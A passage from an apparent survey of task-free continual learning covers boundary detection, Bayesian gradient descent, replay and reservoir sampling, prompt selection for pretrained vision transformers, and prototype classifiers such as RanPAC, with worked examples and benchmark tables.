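### Tasks that return

A learner that detects changes but does not recognise old tasks will treat a returning task as new. MOCA does this by design, because it assumes that every change brings a newly sampled task. It relearns quickly, but Harrison and colleagues note that reusing what it had learned about the task would reduce the data it needs. LargeMonitor compares each batch only with recent images, so a task that returns after a long absence should trigger the same alarm as a new one.

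When Zhu and colleagues gave TAME the second Split MNIST task again after the third, it switched back to the expert for the second task. Lee and colleagues repeated the whole Split MNIST sequence ten times. Their method reached 94.15%, close to the 94.39% it achieved when each task came once and lasted ten times as long. But the network grew from 524,000 to 616,000 weights, so it probably treated some familiar data as a new task. It did not grow on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

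### Thresholds chosen with the tasks in view

All these detectors have settings that determine how large a change must be before they register it, and researchers often choose these settings using knowledge the learner is not supposed to have. Lee and colleagues adjusted α until the number of experts their method created matched the number of tasks in each image-classification stream, which was two, five or 20. On Split MNIST, they set α to e⁻⁴⁰⁰. In theory, α reflects how many groups one expects in the data, and such a tiny value would practically rule out a second group. In practice, they used α as a threshold tuned to the scale of the image likelihoods.

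They argue that the same value of α should work for later tasks if those tasks differ from one another about as much as the earlier ones. A designer could then choose α using the handwritten letters a to m and keep it for the rest of the alphabet. Aljundi and Kelchtermans came closer to this in practice by choosing their settings on the first episode of *The Big Bang Theory*. Zhu and colleagues used the same window and smoothing throughout. Han and colleagues varied FiUni's settings with the model and the benchmark, and with T5-large the minimum interval between new adapters ranged from 10 to 100 steps.

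Yuan and colleagues say that LargeMonitor does not need to be tuned for each dataset, but their results show that the alarm threshold matters. The table gives the detection error with the largest vision model (an error of zero is perfect).

| Alarm threshold, as a multiple of σ | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Tiny ImageNet, overlapping tasks | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 130 | 159 |
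| 6 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 16 | 11 | 47 | 6 | 1 |

A multiple of 2 works perfectly on the two streams with sharp boundaries but very badly on the other two, presumably because it causes constant false alarms. A multiple of 6 works fairly well on all four, so one setting may be enough for streams like these. But Yuan and colleagues could identify that setting only because they knew the true boundaries.

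## Protection that needs no boundary: adaptive step sizes and replay

A learner that protects old knowledge at every training step doesn't have to detect changes, so it needs no detection threshold. It can give each weight its own step size and reduce the step size for important weights, or keep a small sample of the stream and continue training on that sample.

### A step size for every weight

Bayesian gradient descent, which Zeno and colleagues designed for unannounced changes, stores two numbers for each weight. The mean μ is the learner's best estimate, and the standard deviation σ expresses how uncertain that estimate is. For each batch, the method does the following:

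1. It draws several random versions of the network, usually ten. In each version, every weight is μ + εσ, where ε is a fresh random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. It computes the gradient g of the batch's loss for each version.
3. It updates both numbers, with E[·] as the average over the versions:

μ ← μ − ησ² E[g]

σ ← σ√(1 + (½σ E[gε])²) − ½σ² E[gε]

The first update is gradient descent with a step proportional to the variance, σ². The second adjusts σ according to the curvature of the loss. Where the loss curves upward, larger values of ε come with larger gradients, so E[gε] is positive and σ shrinks. For small σ, E[gε] is about hσ, where h is the curvature. If a weight's variance is 0.25, a batch with a curvature of 2 lowers it to about 0.15, zero curvature leaves it unchanged, and a curvature of −2 raises it to 0.41.

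Exact Bayesian updating would add the curvature to 1/σ², giving a variance of 1/(4 + 2) = 0.17 in the first case. So 1/σ² is roughly a running total of curvature, like the importances in online elastic weight consolidation, except that it grows with every batch. An elastic penalty would have no effect if its anchor moved to the current weights before every step. This method avoids that problem because it has no anchor and protects weights by shortening their steps.

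Suppose training on A has left the two-weight network at (1, 1), with variances equal to the inverse of A's curvatures: 1/10 for w₁ and 1/0.1 = 10 for w₂. These variances stay fixed during training on B. B's gradient is the same for both weights, so w₂, which has a hundred times the variance, moves a hundred times as far as w₁. Their sum has to fall from 2 to 0, and w₁ contributes only 0.02 of that. Training ends near (0.98, −0.98), where A's loss is 0.198, the lowest possible for a perfect solution of B.

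But a short step only delays a change. Suppose a third task has the loss ½w₁², which pulls w₁ towards zero. With the variance still at 1/10 and η = 0.1, each step removes 1% of w₁. After 300 steps, w₁ is about 0.05 and A's loss is above 4.5. An elastic penalty with an importance of 10 and an anchor at 0.98 would keep w₁ at about 0.89, however long training lasted.

In the real method, the variances keep changing, which slows this kind of drift, but they could shrink until the network stops learning. Zeno and colleagues prove that the variances always shrink when every batch's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere by at least some fixed amount. Neural networks don't have such simple losses, and after 5,000 passes through MNIST the standard deviations had settled without collapsing to zero.

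The variance is an internal state at each connection, separate from its strength, that controls how easily the connection changes. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* considers such a state essential for learning continually.

### Good results on permuted digits, poor ones on split digits

On Permuted MNIST with abrupt switches and 300 passes through each task, Bayesian gradient descent performed about as well as synaptic intelligence and variational continual learning, which both received the task boundaries. As expected, most of the standard deviations were still near their starting value of 0.06 after the first task, while a small fraction were much lower, and that fraction grew with each task.

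In their 2020 follow-up, Zeno and colleagues report that the same kind of update averaged about 88% accuracy over ten permuted tasks with abrupt switches, and about 94% with gradual switches and a wider network. In the abrupt experiment, it outperformed the improvised methods that consolidate at every step.

A version that also tracks how weights within a layer vary together lost only about two points of average accuracy over the ten abrupt tasks. However, it draws 2,500 random networks per step instead of ten and needs four large matrix decompositions for every layer. Tracking all the relationships exactly would be impractical, since a single layer with 400 inputs and 400 outputs would need about 95 GB of memory.

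Even the simple version is slow. One pass through CIFAR-10 took 7.8 seconds with ordinary gradient descent and 83.8 seconds with ten random networks per step. Two random networks took 18.9 seconds and gave the same accuracy to within 0.3 points, so most of the extra time may be unnecessary.

On class-incremental Split MNIST, Zeno and colleagues got 19.64% accuracy, no better than training without protection. Slowing changes to important weights doesn't help the network tell a 1 from a 2 if it never saw both in the same task. The labels trick raised accuracy to 46.34%, less than half of what joint training achieves.

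The results on Permuted MNIST are harder to explain. When the network had to name both the digit and the permutation, Bayesian gradient descent reached 84.78%, far above synaptic intelligence at 58.52% and elastic weight consolidation at 26.32%. When the network had to name only the digit, Bayesian gradient descent scored 84.40%, slightly below unprotected gradient descent and almost ten points below synaptic intelligence. Permuted tasks may be easy to tell apart because each one scrambles the pixels differently, but that would not explain why the method did so poorly on the easier question. The fairly short training in these tests may have put it at a disadvantage.

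### Keeping most units out of each update

A network can also reduce interference by letting only a few units learn from each example. Lässig, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2023), in *Bio-inspired, task-free continual learning through activity regularization*, combine three mechanisms during training. Feedback from the output error influences each unit's activity. A winner-take-all rule silences the least active units, and their incoming weights from the layer below stay fixed. Connections within each layer learn which units should be active together and which should not.

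This resembles context-dependent gating, except that the input and the error select the active units, so the network needs no task number. At test time, it runs as an ordinary network, without the feedback or the connections within layers.

On Split MNIST, the method performed about as well as elastic weight consolidation and synaptic intelligence in the domain-incremental setting. It did better than both in the class-incremental setting, but they usually score only around 20% there. Neither silencing units nor the connections within layers helped much alone. Lässig and colleagues found a clear benefit only from combining them, and the benefit shrank when they mixed different datasets in one sequence. They suggest that the tasks need to share useful features.

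### Replay and the fair sample

Experience replay adds stored examples to each new batch. In the two-weight example, training on equal amounts of A and B minimises the sum of the two losses and leads to (0.98, −0.80), the joint-training solution. In a class-incremental stream, replay also trains the network on old and new classes together, which protecting the weights cannot do.

Mixing in old examples requires no task information, but filling the buffer might. A common scheme gives each task an equal share, so the learner has to know the tasks. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) uses reservoir sampling instead, an older technique for drawing a fair sample from a stream of unknown length. For a buffer with m slots, it works like this:

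1. Store the first m items.
2. When item n arrives, pick a random whole number from 1 to n.
3. If the number is m or less, put the new item in that slot and discard the old one. Otherwise, discard the new item.

After n items, each of them is in the buffer with probability m/n. This is true when n = m, because the buffer then holds everything. Suppose it is true after n items. Item n + 1 enters with probability m/(n + 1). An item already in the buffer is replaced only if the random number points to its slot, which happens with probability 1/(n + 1), so it stays with probability n/(n + 1). Each earlier item is therefore in the buffer with probability (m/n) × n/(n + 1) = m/(n + 1), the same as the new item. The learner only has to count the items it has seen to keep these probabilities equal.

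Suppose a buffer has 200 slots and a stream has 10,000 items in five equal phases. At the end of the first phase, all 200 slots hold items from that phase. After the second phase, about 100 still do, and at the end of the stream each phase fills about 40 slots.

However, each item has the same chance of being in the sample, so longer tasks fill more of it. A phase of 500 items would keep about 10 slots, give or take three. A phase of 50 would keep one on average, with a 36% chance of keeping none. If the short phase contained a rare but important kind of example, the learner would have almost nothing to replay. It can't correct the imbalance without labels, boundaries or some other way of recognising that those 50 items belonged together.

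The reservoir also becomes slow to take in new data. In the example, the last item has a 2% chance of entering. *Improvements of Dark Experience Replay and Reservoir Sampling towards Better Balance* (2025) describes a version with a second buffer for the most recent items. When this buffer overflows, the items that leave it go through the reservoir's random selection. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the weight of old data relative to recent data.

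### Choosing what to store and what to replay

Random choice may waste memory slots on near-duplicates. *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (Aljundi, Lin and colleagues, 2019) builds on gradient episodic memory, which requires that an update not oppose the gradient of any stored example. Its method looks for the small set of examples that comes closest to enforcing this requirement for all past examples. The paper shows that this amounts to storing examples whose gradients point in diverse directions.

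For instance, suppose three examples have gradients (1, 0), (0.98, 0.2) and (0, 1), and there is room for two. Keeping the first and third is enough, because the second gradient is a mixture of them with positive weights, so an update that opposes neither can't oppose the second. If the learner kept the first two, it would accept an update with gradient (0.1, −0.4), which raises the loss on the third example.

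**Maximally interfered retrieval**, proposed by Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019) in *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval*, replays the stored examples that the coming update would harm most. It does not change how examples are stored. The learner makes a trial update on the new batch, measures how much the loss rises on a set of candidates from the buffer, and undoes the update. It then trains on the new batch together with the candidates whose loss rose most. An example whose loss would rise from 0.1 to 0.9 takes priority over one whose loss would rise from 1.5 to 1.6, even though the second has the higher loss.

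*Gradient-based Editing of Memory Examples for Online Task-free Continual Learning* (Jin, Sadhu and colleagues, 2020) compared these methods without giving them task identities or boundaries. The network saw each new example once. The buffer held 500 examples, and each MNIST task had 1,000.

| Method | Split MNIST | Permuted MNIST | Rotated MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.80% | 66.34% | 41.24% | 18.49% |
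| Bayesian gradient descent | 13.54% | 19.38% | 77.94% | 18.23% |
| Averaged gradient episodic memory | 29.02% | 72.17% | 50.77% | 18.49% |
| Experience replay | 81.07% | 78.65% | 76.71% | 33.30% |
| Gradient-based selection | 84.16% | 77.43% | 73.66% | 28.02% |
| Maximally interfered retrieval | 85.72% | 79.13% | 77.50% | 34.42% |
| Shuffled stream, one pass | 85.99% | 73.58% | 81.30% | 62.23% |
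| Shuffled stream, many passes | 93.87% | 87.40% | 91.38% | 76.36% |

Plain replay with a random buffer accounted for most of the improvement on the two split datasets. Gradient-based selection beat it only on Split MNIST. Maximally interfered retrieval beat it on every dataset, though usually by about a point. Training on stored examples was far more effective than using them only to correct the gradient, as averaged gradient episodic memory does.

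Bayesian gradient descent did much worse on permuted digits than a network with no protection. Too little training may be part of the reason, since the method had a single pass through 1,000 examples, compared with up to 300 passes through a far larger set earlier. But that can't be the whole explanation, because it had no more training on rotated digits and still got the best score of any continual learner in the table.

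On Permuted MNIST, replay beat a single pass through a shuffled stream, because it trains on stored examples repeatedly and so gets more training from the same data. On Split CIFAR-10, replay did much worse than the single pass, and better retrieval hardly helped. Adding one or two extra batches of stored images per step slightly lowered the accuracy of maximally interfered retrieval. Randomly cropping and flipping the stored images raised the accuracy of plain replay from 33.30% to 46.29%, probably because the network had been memorising the few images in storage.

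Jin and colleagues tried to counter this memorisation by changing each stored example slightly in the direction that makes the next update harm it more. This scored 1.5 points higher than plain replay on Split CIFAR-10 and took about one and a half times as long.

Gradual transitions between tasks did little harm to plain replay. When examples of the next task began to appear halfway through the current one, it scored 79.74% on Split MNIST and 37.15% on Split CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 score was higher than with sharp boundaries. Reservoir sampling has no consolidation step for a blurred boundary to disrupt.

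Replay also compared well with a method that detects changes and adds experts. Jin and colleagues gave replay as much storage as Lee and colleagues' mixture of experts used in total. On Split MNIST, replay reached 92.67%, against the 93.23% that Lee and colleagues had reported. On Split CIFAR-10, it reached 62.96% against 45.21%.

### Stored outputs instead of an old model

Dark experience replay preserves old outputs, as learning without forgetting does, but without saving a copy of the network. When an example enters the buffer, the learner also stores the network's current outputs for it, and later training penalises departures from those outputs. Because the outputs are saved with each example, the learner doesn't need to know when one task ends and another begins.

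Many of the stored outputs come from a network that was still learning. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* reports that replaying these imperfect outputs helps, leading to flatter minima and predicted probabilities that better match how often the network is right.

However, outputs recorded just after an abrupt change can be badly wrong. A network that has seen only 0s and 1s might classify its first 2 as a 0 with 97% confidence, and replay would then keep reinforcing that mistake. DER++, an extended version that Kim and colleagues used in their comparison, therefore also trains on the correct labels of stored examples.

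### What if the buffer does all the work?

GDumb, short for "Greedy Sampler and Dumb Learner", is a simple baseline meant to expose weaknesses in more elaborate methods. It stores examples in a buffer, with an equal share for each class. When the buffer is full and a new class arrives, it removes examples of the largest class to make room. To make predictions, it trains a new network from scratch on the buffer alone. *FETCH* (2024) notes that GDumb outperformed many earlier methods.

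With 500 slots, GDumb's network would learn CIFAR-10 from 50 images per class, or 1% of the training set. If a continual learner that trains on the whole stream does no better, it has gained nothing from the other 99%. According to *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024), GDumb's central claim is that methods need not minimise forgetting of earlier examples, because training on the latest memory can fully recover performance on them. The table above has no row for a network trained only on the final buffer, so we can't tell from it how much replay learned from examples it did not keep.

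*Random Representations* reports that features computed from raw pixels by a fixed random function consistently outperform the features that deep networks learn in online continual learning. If so, networks in these single-pass tests may be learning poor features to begin with, regardless of how much they later forget.

*Rehearsal revealed* (2021) questions whether GDumb counts as a continual learner, because nothing it learns from one task helps it with the next, so the only thing left to study is which examples to store. The objection is fair, but it doesn't weaken GDumb as a control. *Rehearsal revealed* also suggests that GDumb succeeds because a network trained from scratch can find a better solution for all the stored examples, while one trained with replay stays in the low-loss region it found for the first task.

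GDumb uses class labels to decide what to store, so it protects short phases better than a reservoir does, but only in some streams. In a class-incremental stream with ten classes, two classes that appear in just 500 of 10,000 items still get a fifth of the slots. In the odd-or-even version of Split MNIST, every task has the same two labels, so balancing them doesn't protect a short task.

### Does optimal learning require perfect memory?

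Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD*, give a theoretical reason to expect replay to do well. Their argument runs as follows:

1. For each task, some set of weight settings is good enough by a chosen standard, such as an error below a fixed limit.
2. After each task, an optimal learner has weights that are good enough for every task so far. These weights must lie in the overlap of all the sets.
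3. Finding a point in an overlap is at least as hard as deciding whether the sets overlap at all. For sufficiently complicated sets, this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.
4. Any permitted task may come next. To be sure of finding the overlap with it, the learner must be able to reconstruct every option that is still open, apart from options that no permitted task could tell apart.

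The last step is called perfect memory. Suppose a network has four possible settings, numbered 1 to 4. The first task allows 1, 2 and 3, and the learner picks 2. If the next task allows 3 and 4, the learner must move to 3, and if it allows 1 and 4, the learner must move to 1. A learner that remembered only its choice of 2 could not rule out 4 in either case.

Perfect memory in this sense does not require storing all the data. In the two-weight example, the anchor and the two curvatures describe A's loss completely, so elastic weight consolidation needs only four numbers for a perfect memory of A. Real losses are more complex, and Knoblauch and colleagues argue that penalties fail because they rely on strong, usually false assumptions about the shape of the overlap.

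The hardness result is less convincing than the memory result. Their main example is a linear model that must fit every data point to within a fixed error, and they say that even this is NP-hard. But finding one setting that satisfies a list of linear inequalities is linear programming, which can be solved in polynomial time. Describing all the settings that satisfy them can be much harder, but the learner needs only one. Hardness is more plausible for neural networks, but it isn't specific to continual learning, since perfectly fitting even a tiny network to a fixed dataset can be NP-hard.

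Both results also concern the worst case. The learner must succeed on every sequence of permitted tasks, and even a small loss on one old task counts as failure. Some of the task collections in the proofs include tasks with no common solution, so no learner could succeed on them. Knoblauch and colleagues point out that many NP-hard problems have fast approximate solutions with guarantees, and that nobody had yet tried to derive such guarantees for continual learning.

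This argument doesn't rule out a learner that does well on ordinary streams with limited memory. It also doesn't explain why 500 random images should be enough for Split MNIST, since a buffer that size is far from perfect memory. With minor changes, the argument also applies to learners that receive the task label, so the difficulty it describes doesn't come from missing task information.

### Where replay is costly or harmful

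Some learners can't store examples. A hospital may have no right to keep patients' scans after training, and a licence may forbid a company to keep the images it trains on. Zeno and colleagues give privacy and ownership as reasons to develop methods without stored data. *FETCH* saves space in GDumb's buffer through compression. It passes each image through a fixed pretrained encoder, stores a compressed version of the result and retrains only the classification head. The buffer still contains information derived from the original images.

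The memory needed for replay is often a minor problem. An uncompressed CIFAR image takes 3,072 bytes, so 2,000 of them need about 6 MB. Bayesian gradient descent stores an extra number for every weight, which takes 44 MB for a network with 11 million weights at 32-bit precision. The same memory could hold about 14,000 CIFAR images.

Computation may matter more than storage. Replaying as many old examples as new ones roughly doubles the work per step, and maximally interfered retrieval adds three forward passes and one backward pass. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work that limits computation but not storage, because this better matches some real situations.

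They also tested what happens when old labels stop being right. In one stream, a network classified digits as odd or even, and each phase introduced two new digits. In the other, all ten digits appeared throughout, but the rule changed with each phase: even, above four, a multiple of three, prime (counting one as prime), or between two and five. A 6 meets the first three rules but not the last two. Replay drew on a memory of 500 images. The scores are Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, averaged over the phases seen so far and over the stream.

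| Method | New digits, same rule | Same digits, new rule |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Averaged gradient episodic memory | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Experience replay | 0.94 | 0.27 |

The second column is little evidence about replay in particular, because no network could do well there without information about which rule applies. Replay did hurt performance on the current rule. The unprotected network learned each new rule, but the network with replay had great difficulty doing so, because half of every training batch could contain answers based on an older rule.

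The learners in this experiment received the boundaries between phases. A learner could use them to empty its buffer whenever the data change, which would help in the second stream but would discard correct and useful examples in the first. To handle both streams, it would need information about whether a change adds to what it has learned or contradicts it, which a boundary signal doesn't provide.

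## Pretrained image models: selecting prompts and comparing prototypes

Replay repeatedly repairs a network whose weights are all still changing. With a large pretrained image model, a learner can instead leave almost every weight unchanged. Most of the experiments below use ViT-B/16, which has about 84 million weights and is pretrained on ImageNet or on a larger version with about 21,000 classes. It cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a vector and combines the vectors in a stack of attention layers to produce a feature vector of 768 numbers. If the model's weights stay frozen, the learner can forget only through the small parts it adds.

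Those parts can still forget a great deal. In *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) froze the model and trained only an output layer on Split CIFAR-100, one task after another. Accuracy was 17.72%, compared with 90.85% for fine-tuning the whole model on all the data at once. The output layer had lost most of what it learned, even though the frozen features were unchanged.

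### Choosing prompts from a pool

Learning to Prompt (Wang et al.) adds prompts to the frozen model. Each prompt is a short list of trainable vectors placed in front of the image's patch vectors. The attention layers combine the two, so the prompt influences the final features without changing the model's weights.

For CIFAR-100, the learner has a pool of ten prompts with five vectors each. Every prompt has a key, a trainable vector that determines which images use it. The method handles each image as follows:

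1. It runs the image through the frozen model without prompts. The resulting feature vector is the query.
2. It finds the five keys whose directions are closest to the query's.
3. It runs the image through the model again with those five prompts attached, and the output layer predicts the class.
4. During training, it adjusts the output layer and the selected prompts to lower the loss, and moves the selected keys closer to the query.

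The method selects prompts the same way in training and at test time, so it needs neither task identities nor task boundaries. On a version of CIFAR-100 in which the classes changed gradually, it reached 88.34% accuracy in a single pass, compared with 83.83% with sharp boundaries and five passes through each task. Wang and colleagues suggest that smooth transitions help the method consolidate knowledge in the prompts. Another possible reason is that gradual change puts more pairs of classes in the same batch, where the output layer can compare them.

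Task boundaries are optional but can improve accuracy considerably. When the learner has them, it records how often earlier tasks used each prompt and multiplies each key's distance from the query by that frequency. Suppose one key has a distance of 0.2 and a frequency of 0.6, and another has a distance of 0.3 and a frequency of 0.1. The products are 0.12 and 0.03, so the learner picks the second prompt, although its key is further away. On a sequence of five very different image datasets, accuracy was 81.14% with this rule and 62.26% without it.

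DualPrompt, a follow-up, has a prompt for each task and a global prompt, which *Key-Value Pair-Free Continual Learner via Task-Specific Prompt-Prototype* (2026) describes as capturing what the tasks share. During training, the task identity determines which task prompt to train. At test time, the learner picks the task prompt whose key is closest to the query, which is a form of task inference.

Other methods change how the learner selects prompts. S-Prompt also trains one prompt per task, but it groups each task's features into clusters and uses the prompt of the task whose cluster centre is nearest to the input's features, according to the survey *Continual Learning with Pre-Trained Models* (2024). *CODA-Prompt* (2022) uses a weighted sum of prompt components instead of selecting a prompt. It also trains the keys to reduce classification errors, whereas Learning to Prompt only moves them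 towards the queries.

### Is the selection doing anything?

*Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* examines whether these choices improve accuracy. Its main test stream is Si-Blurry, which *Online Class Incremental Learning on Stochastic Blurry Task Boundary* (2023) introduced to imitate a world where new classes keep arriving and task boundaries vary at random. For CIFAR-100, the researchers construct it like this:

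1. They randomly label half of the classes "disjoint" and the other half "blurry".
2. They divide both groups at random among the tasks.
3. They take 10% of the images from the blurry classes and scatter them across all tasks.

With 500 training images per class, step 3 scatters 2,500 of the 50,000 images. A disjoint class appears in only one task, while a blurry class appears mostly in one task but also in the others. The learner receives each image once, with its class label but no task identity or boundary signal.

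The researchers first looked at which prompts existing methods selected. In Learning to Prompt and in MVP, the method introduced with Si-Blurry, the selection had no meaningful relation to an image's class. MISA, the strongest earlier method on this stream, separated the classes slightly better but rarely or never used some of its prompts. DualPrompt had task identities during training but chose the right task's prompt less than half the time. Guessing among the ten tasks would be right 10% of the time, so DualPrompt's keys held some information about the task, but not enough to select prompts reliably.

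They then changed only the selection in a version of MISA and measured final accuracy on Si-Blurry CIFAR-100:

| Prompts to choose from | Selection | Final accuracy | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Closest key | 82.12% | 560,000 |
| 10 | Random | 81.85% | 553,000 |
| 1 | None | 82.38% | 138,000 |

The differences are much smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was nearly two points. Choosing the closest key was therefore no better than choosing at random, and one prompt did as well as ten.

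### One prompt and a better output layer

The study's alternative, SinglePrompt, adds the same trainable vectors to the first five attention layers for every image. The other two changes are to the output layer.

The first is to score each class by the cosine of the angle between its weight vector and the image's features, which ignores the weight vector's length. Classes learned early tended to have shorter weight vectors, which put them at a disadvantage in an ordinary output layer. Suppose the features have length 1, an early class has weights of length 1 and a cosine of 0.8, and a later class has weights of length 1.5 and a cosine of 0.6. An ordinary output layer scores them 0.8 and 0.9, so the later class wins despite matching the features less well. With cosine scoring, the early class wins.

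The second change is the labels trick from Zeno and colleagues, which leaves classes missing from the current batch out of the loss.

The table shows final accuracy on Si-Blurry streams without stored images. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 23.07% | 21.97% | 16.87% |
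| Learning to Prompt | 41.63% | 35.05% | 19.55% |
| DualPrompt | 56.82% | 48.72% | 29.24% |
| MVP | 62.59% | 52.78% | 31.96% |
| MISA | 80.98% | 74.84% | 43.92% |
| SinglePrompt | 87.53% | 82.87% | 58.88% |

SinglePrompt also took less than half as long to train as MISA, presumably in part because it does not need an extra pass through the model to compute a query.

Most of SinglePrompt's success comes from its output layer. Without masking the missing classes, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 51.81%, but MISA uses the same masking, so masking cannot explain SinglePrompt's 6.55-point lead over MISA. Most of that lead came from the cosine output layer. With an ordinary output layer instead, SinglePrompt scored 82.37%, only 1.4 points above MISA.

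Storing 500 images lowered SinglePrompt's accuracy to 85.61% on CIFAR-100 and 74.45% on Tiny ImageNet. Replay puts old classes back into the batch, which removes their mask and may expose them to interference again. With 2,000 stored images, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose to 88.34%.

The figure for Learning to Prompt is less than half of what Wang and colleagues reported on their own single-pass stream without boundaries, and its standard deviation across runs was almost 13 points. The two streams and their training settings differ, so the gap between Learning to Prompt and SinglePrompt may not hold on other streams.

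### When a choice of prompts could matter

Random selection may work because the prompts are nearly interchangeable. *Learning Probabilistic Prompt for Continual Learning* (2026) found that the prompts in several existing methods had pairwise similarities of about 1.0, the maximum, and that adding more prompts did not make them more diverse. *Reflecting on the State of Rehearsal-Free* (2024) had already concluded that methods of this kind work because their selection collapses, leaving them close to ordinary tuning with a single prompt. In its experiments, which included a version that always received the right selection, using task-specific information tended to lower accuracy.

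Better prompt matching has improved accuracy in at least one case. *Multiple Queries with Multiple Keys* (2025) gives each task its own query as well as its own keys. It reports that this improves the rate at which the selected prompt matches the image's task by up to 32.82%, and raises accuracy on three datasets. However, training a separate query for each task requires knowing which task the training data belong to.

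Wang and colleagues also found that replacing the pool with one prompt reduced accuracy from 81.14% to 51.96% on their sequence of five datasets. The 2026 experiments each split a single dataset into tasks, so their tasks were more alike. A single prompt may be enough for such tasks but not for a mixture of, say, digits and photographs. SinglePrompt's output layer might also have prevented some of the drop in accuracy that Wang and colleagues saw.

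### Storing each class as a mean

Much of the forgetting happens in the output layer, so another option is to stop training that layer by gradient descent. A prototype classifier stores the mean feature vector of each class and assigns an image to the class with the nearest mean. It updates each mean using only a running sum of the class's feature vectors and a count of them.

Suppose each image's features are two numbers instead of 768. Class A has two training images, with features (0, 1) and (4, 1), and class B has two, with features (6, 2) and (6, 4). The table shows the running sums when the classes arrive one after the other and when their images arrive mixed, in the order (6, 4), (4, 1), (6, 2), (0, 1).

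| Images so far | A then B: sum for A | A then B: sum for B | Mixed: sum for A | Mixed: sum for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (6, 4) |
| 2 | (4, 2) | (0, 0) | (4, 1) | (6, 4) |
| 3 | (4, 2) | (6, 2) | (4, 1) | (12, 6) |
| 4 | (4, 2) | (12, 6) | (4, 2) | (12, 6) |

Both orders end with the same sums, and dividing by two gives means of (2, 1) for A and (6, 3) for B. The means are independent of order for any number of images and classes, because the order of the terms does not affect a sum. Order can change the result of gradient descent, because each step depends on the weights that earlier steps produced.

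The learner uses the class label to choose which sum to add an image to, so it needs no task identity or boundary signal. If a class returns after a long absence, the learner adds its new images to the old sum. Like the generative classifier, this classifier compares classes at test time, so it can compare classes that never appeared together.

The plain distance treats every direction alike, which can be misleading when features vary more in some directions than in others. A shared covariance matrix corrects for this, and the learner can compute it from running sums too. In the example, it adds up the products of the feature entries over all four images:

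- First entry squared: 0 + 16 + 36 + 36 = 88
- First entry times second: 0 + 4 + 12 + 24 = 40
- Second entry squared: 1 + 1 + 4 + 16 = 22

The class means account for 80, 40 and 20 of these totals. Subtracting these amounts leaves 8, 0 and 2. Dividing by the number of images, four, gives a variance of 2 along the first direction, a covariance of 0 between the two directions, and a variance of 0.5 along the second.

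This changes the predicted class for an image with features (5, 1). Its squared distance is 9 from A's mean and 5 from B's, so the plain rule assigns it to B. Dividing each squared difference by the variance in its direction gives 9/2 + 0 = 4.5 for A and 1/2 + 4/0.5 = 8.5 for B, so the corrected rule assigns it to A. The image differs from A's mean only in the direction in which images of the same class vary a lot.

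### RanPAC and its successors

McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *RanPAC*, add a fixed random layer that expands the 768 features to 10,000 numbers, h, and passes them through a nonlinear function. This makes the classes easier to separate with a linear rule. The score for class c is

hᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹s_c

Here s_c is the sum of the expanded features for class c, G is the sum of hhᵀ over all training images, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that stabilises the inverse. For a given λ, an output layer trained on all the data at once, with a squared-error loss and a penalty on large weights, would give exactly the same scores. Storing G takes a lot of memory because it has 100 million entries, more than the pretrained model has weights.

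The full method also adapts the features. It trains a small add-on module on the first task and then freezes it, so the learner has to know when the first task ends. The final result also depends on which classes come first. Omitting this step makes the method fully independent of boundaries but lowers accuracy on most datasets. McDonnell and colleagues report the following final accuracies with ten tasks, where Cars is a collection of photographs of 196 kinds of car:

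| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean | 83.4% | 61.2% | 37.7% |
| Learning to Prompt | 84.6% | 72.4% | 38.2% |
| CODA-Prompt | 86.3% | 75.5% | 43.2% |
| RanPAC without first-task adaptation | 89.0% | 71.8% | 66.0% |
| RanPAC | 92.2% | 77.9% | 77.5% |
| Joint fine-tuning | 93.8% | 86.6% | 86.9% |

*Enhancing Pretrained Model-based Continual Representation Learning via Guided Random Projection* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses the first task to choose the random layer as well. It keeps only random units that help classify the first task's images. With ten new classes per task, it reached 77.12% on ImageNet-R, compared with 83.67% for joint fine-tuning. On ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in 200 classes, it reached 66.45%, compared with 67.53% for joint fine-tuning.

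Li and colleagues' results also confirm the order-independence argument. They divided the 200 classes of ImageNet-R into either 20 or 40 tasks. A nearest-mean classifier without adaptation scored 54.55% both times, and KLDA, which also uses running statistics of frozen features, scored 64.82% both times. CODA-Prompt fell from 68.03% with 20 tasks to 57.52% with 40. Their new method also fell, from 77.12% to 72.64%, probably because it had only five classes to learn from in the first task instead of ten.

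KLDA scores 19 points below joint fine-tuning, although *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* reports that the method can match it. To match joint fine-tuning, KLDA evidently needs frozen features that suit the data, in addition to avoiding forgetting.

### Did the model already know the classes?

The most serious objection to these results is that the pretraining data may already include the test classes, or even the test images. For example, all of ImageNet-R's classes come from ImageNet, so a model pretrained on ImageNet's labels has already learned to tell those classes apart in photographs.

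An extreme version uses CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with text, without any further training. *CLIP model is an Efficient Continual Learner* (2022) reports that CLIP beat the best continual-learning methods this way, but acknowledges that CLIP may have seen some of the classes during pretraining. CLIP cannot forget in this setup because it never trains on the stream, which also means it learns nothing from the stream.

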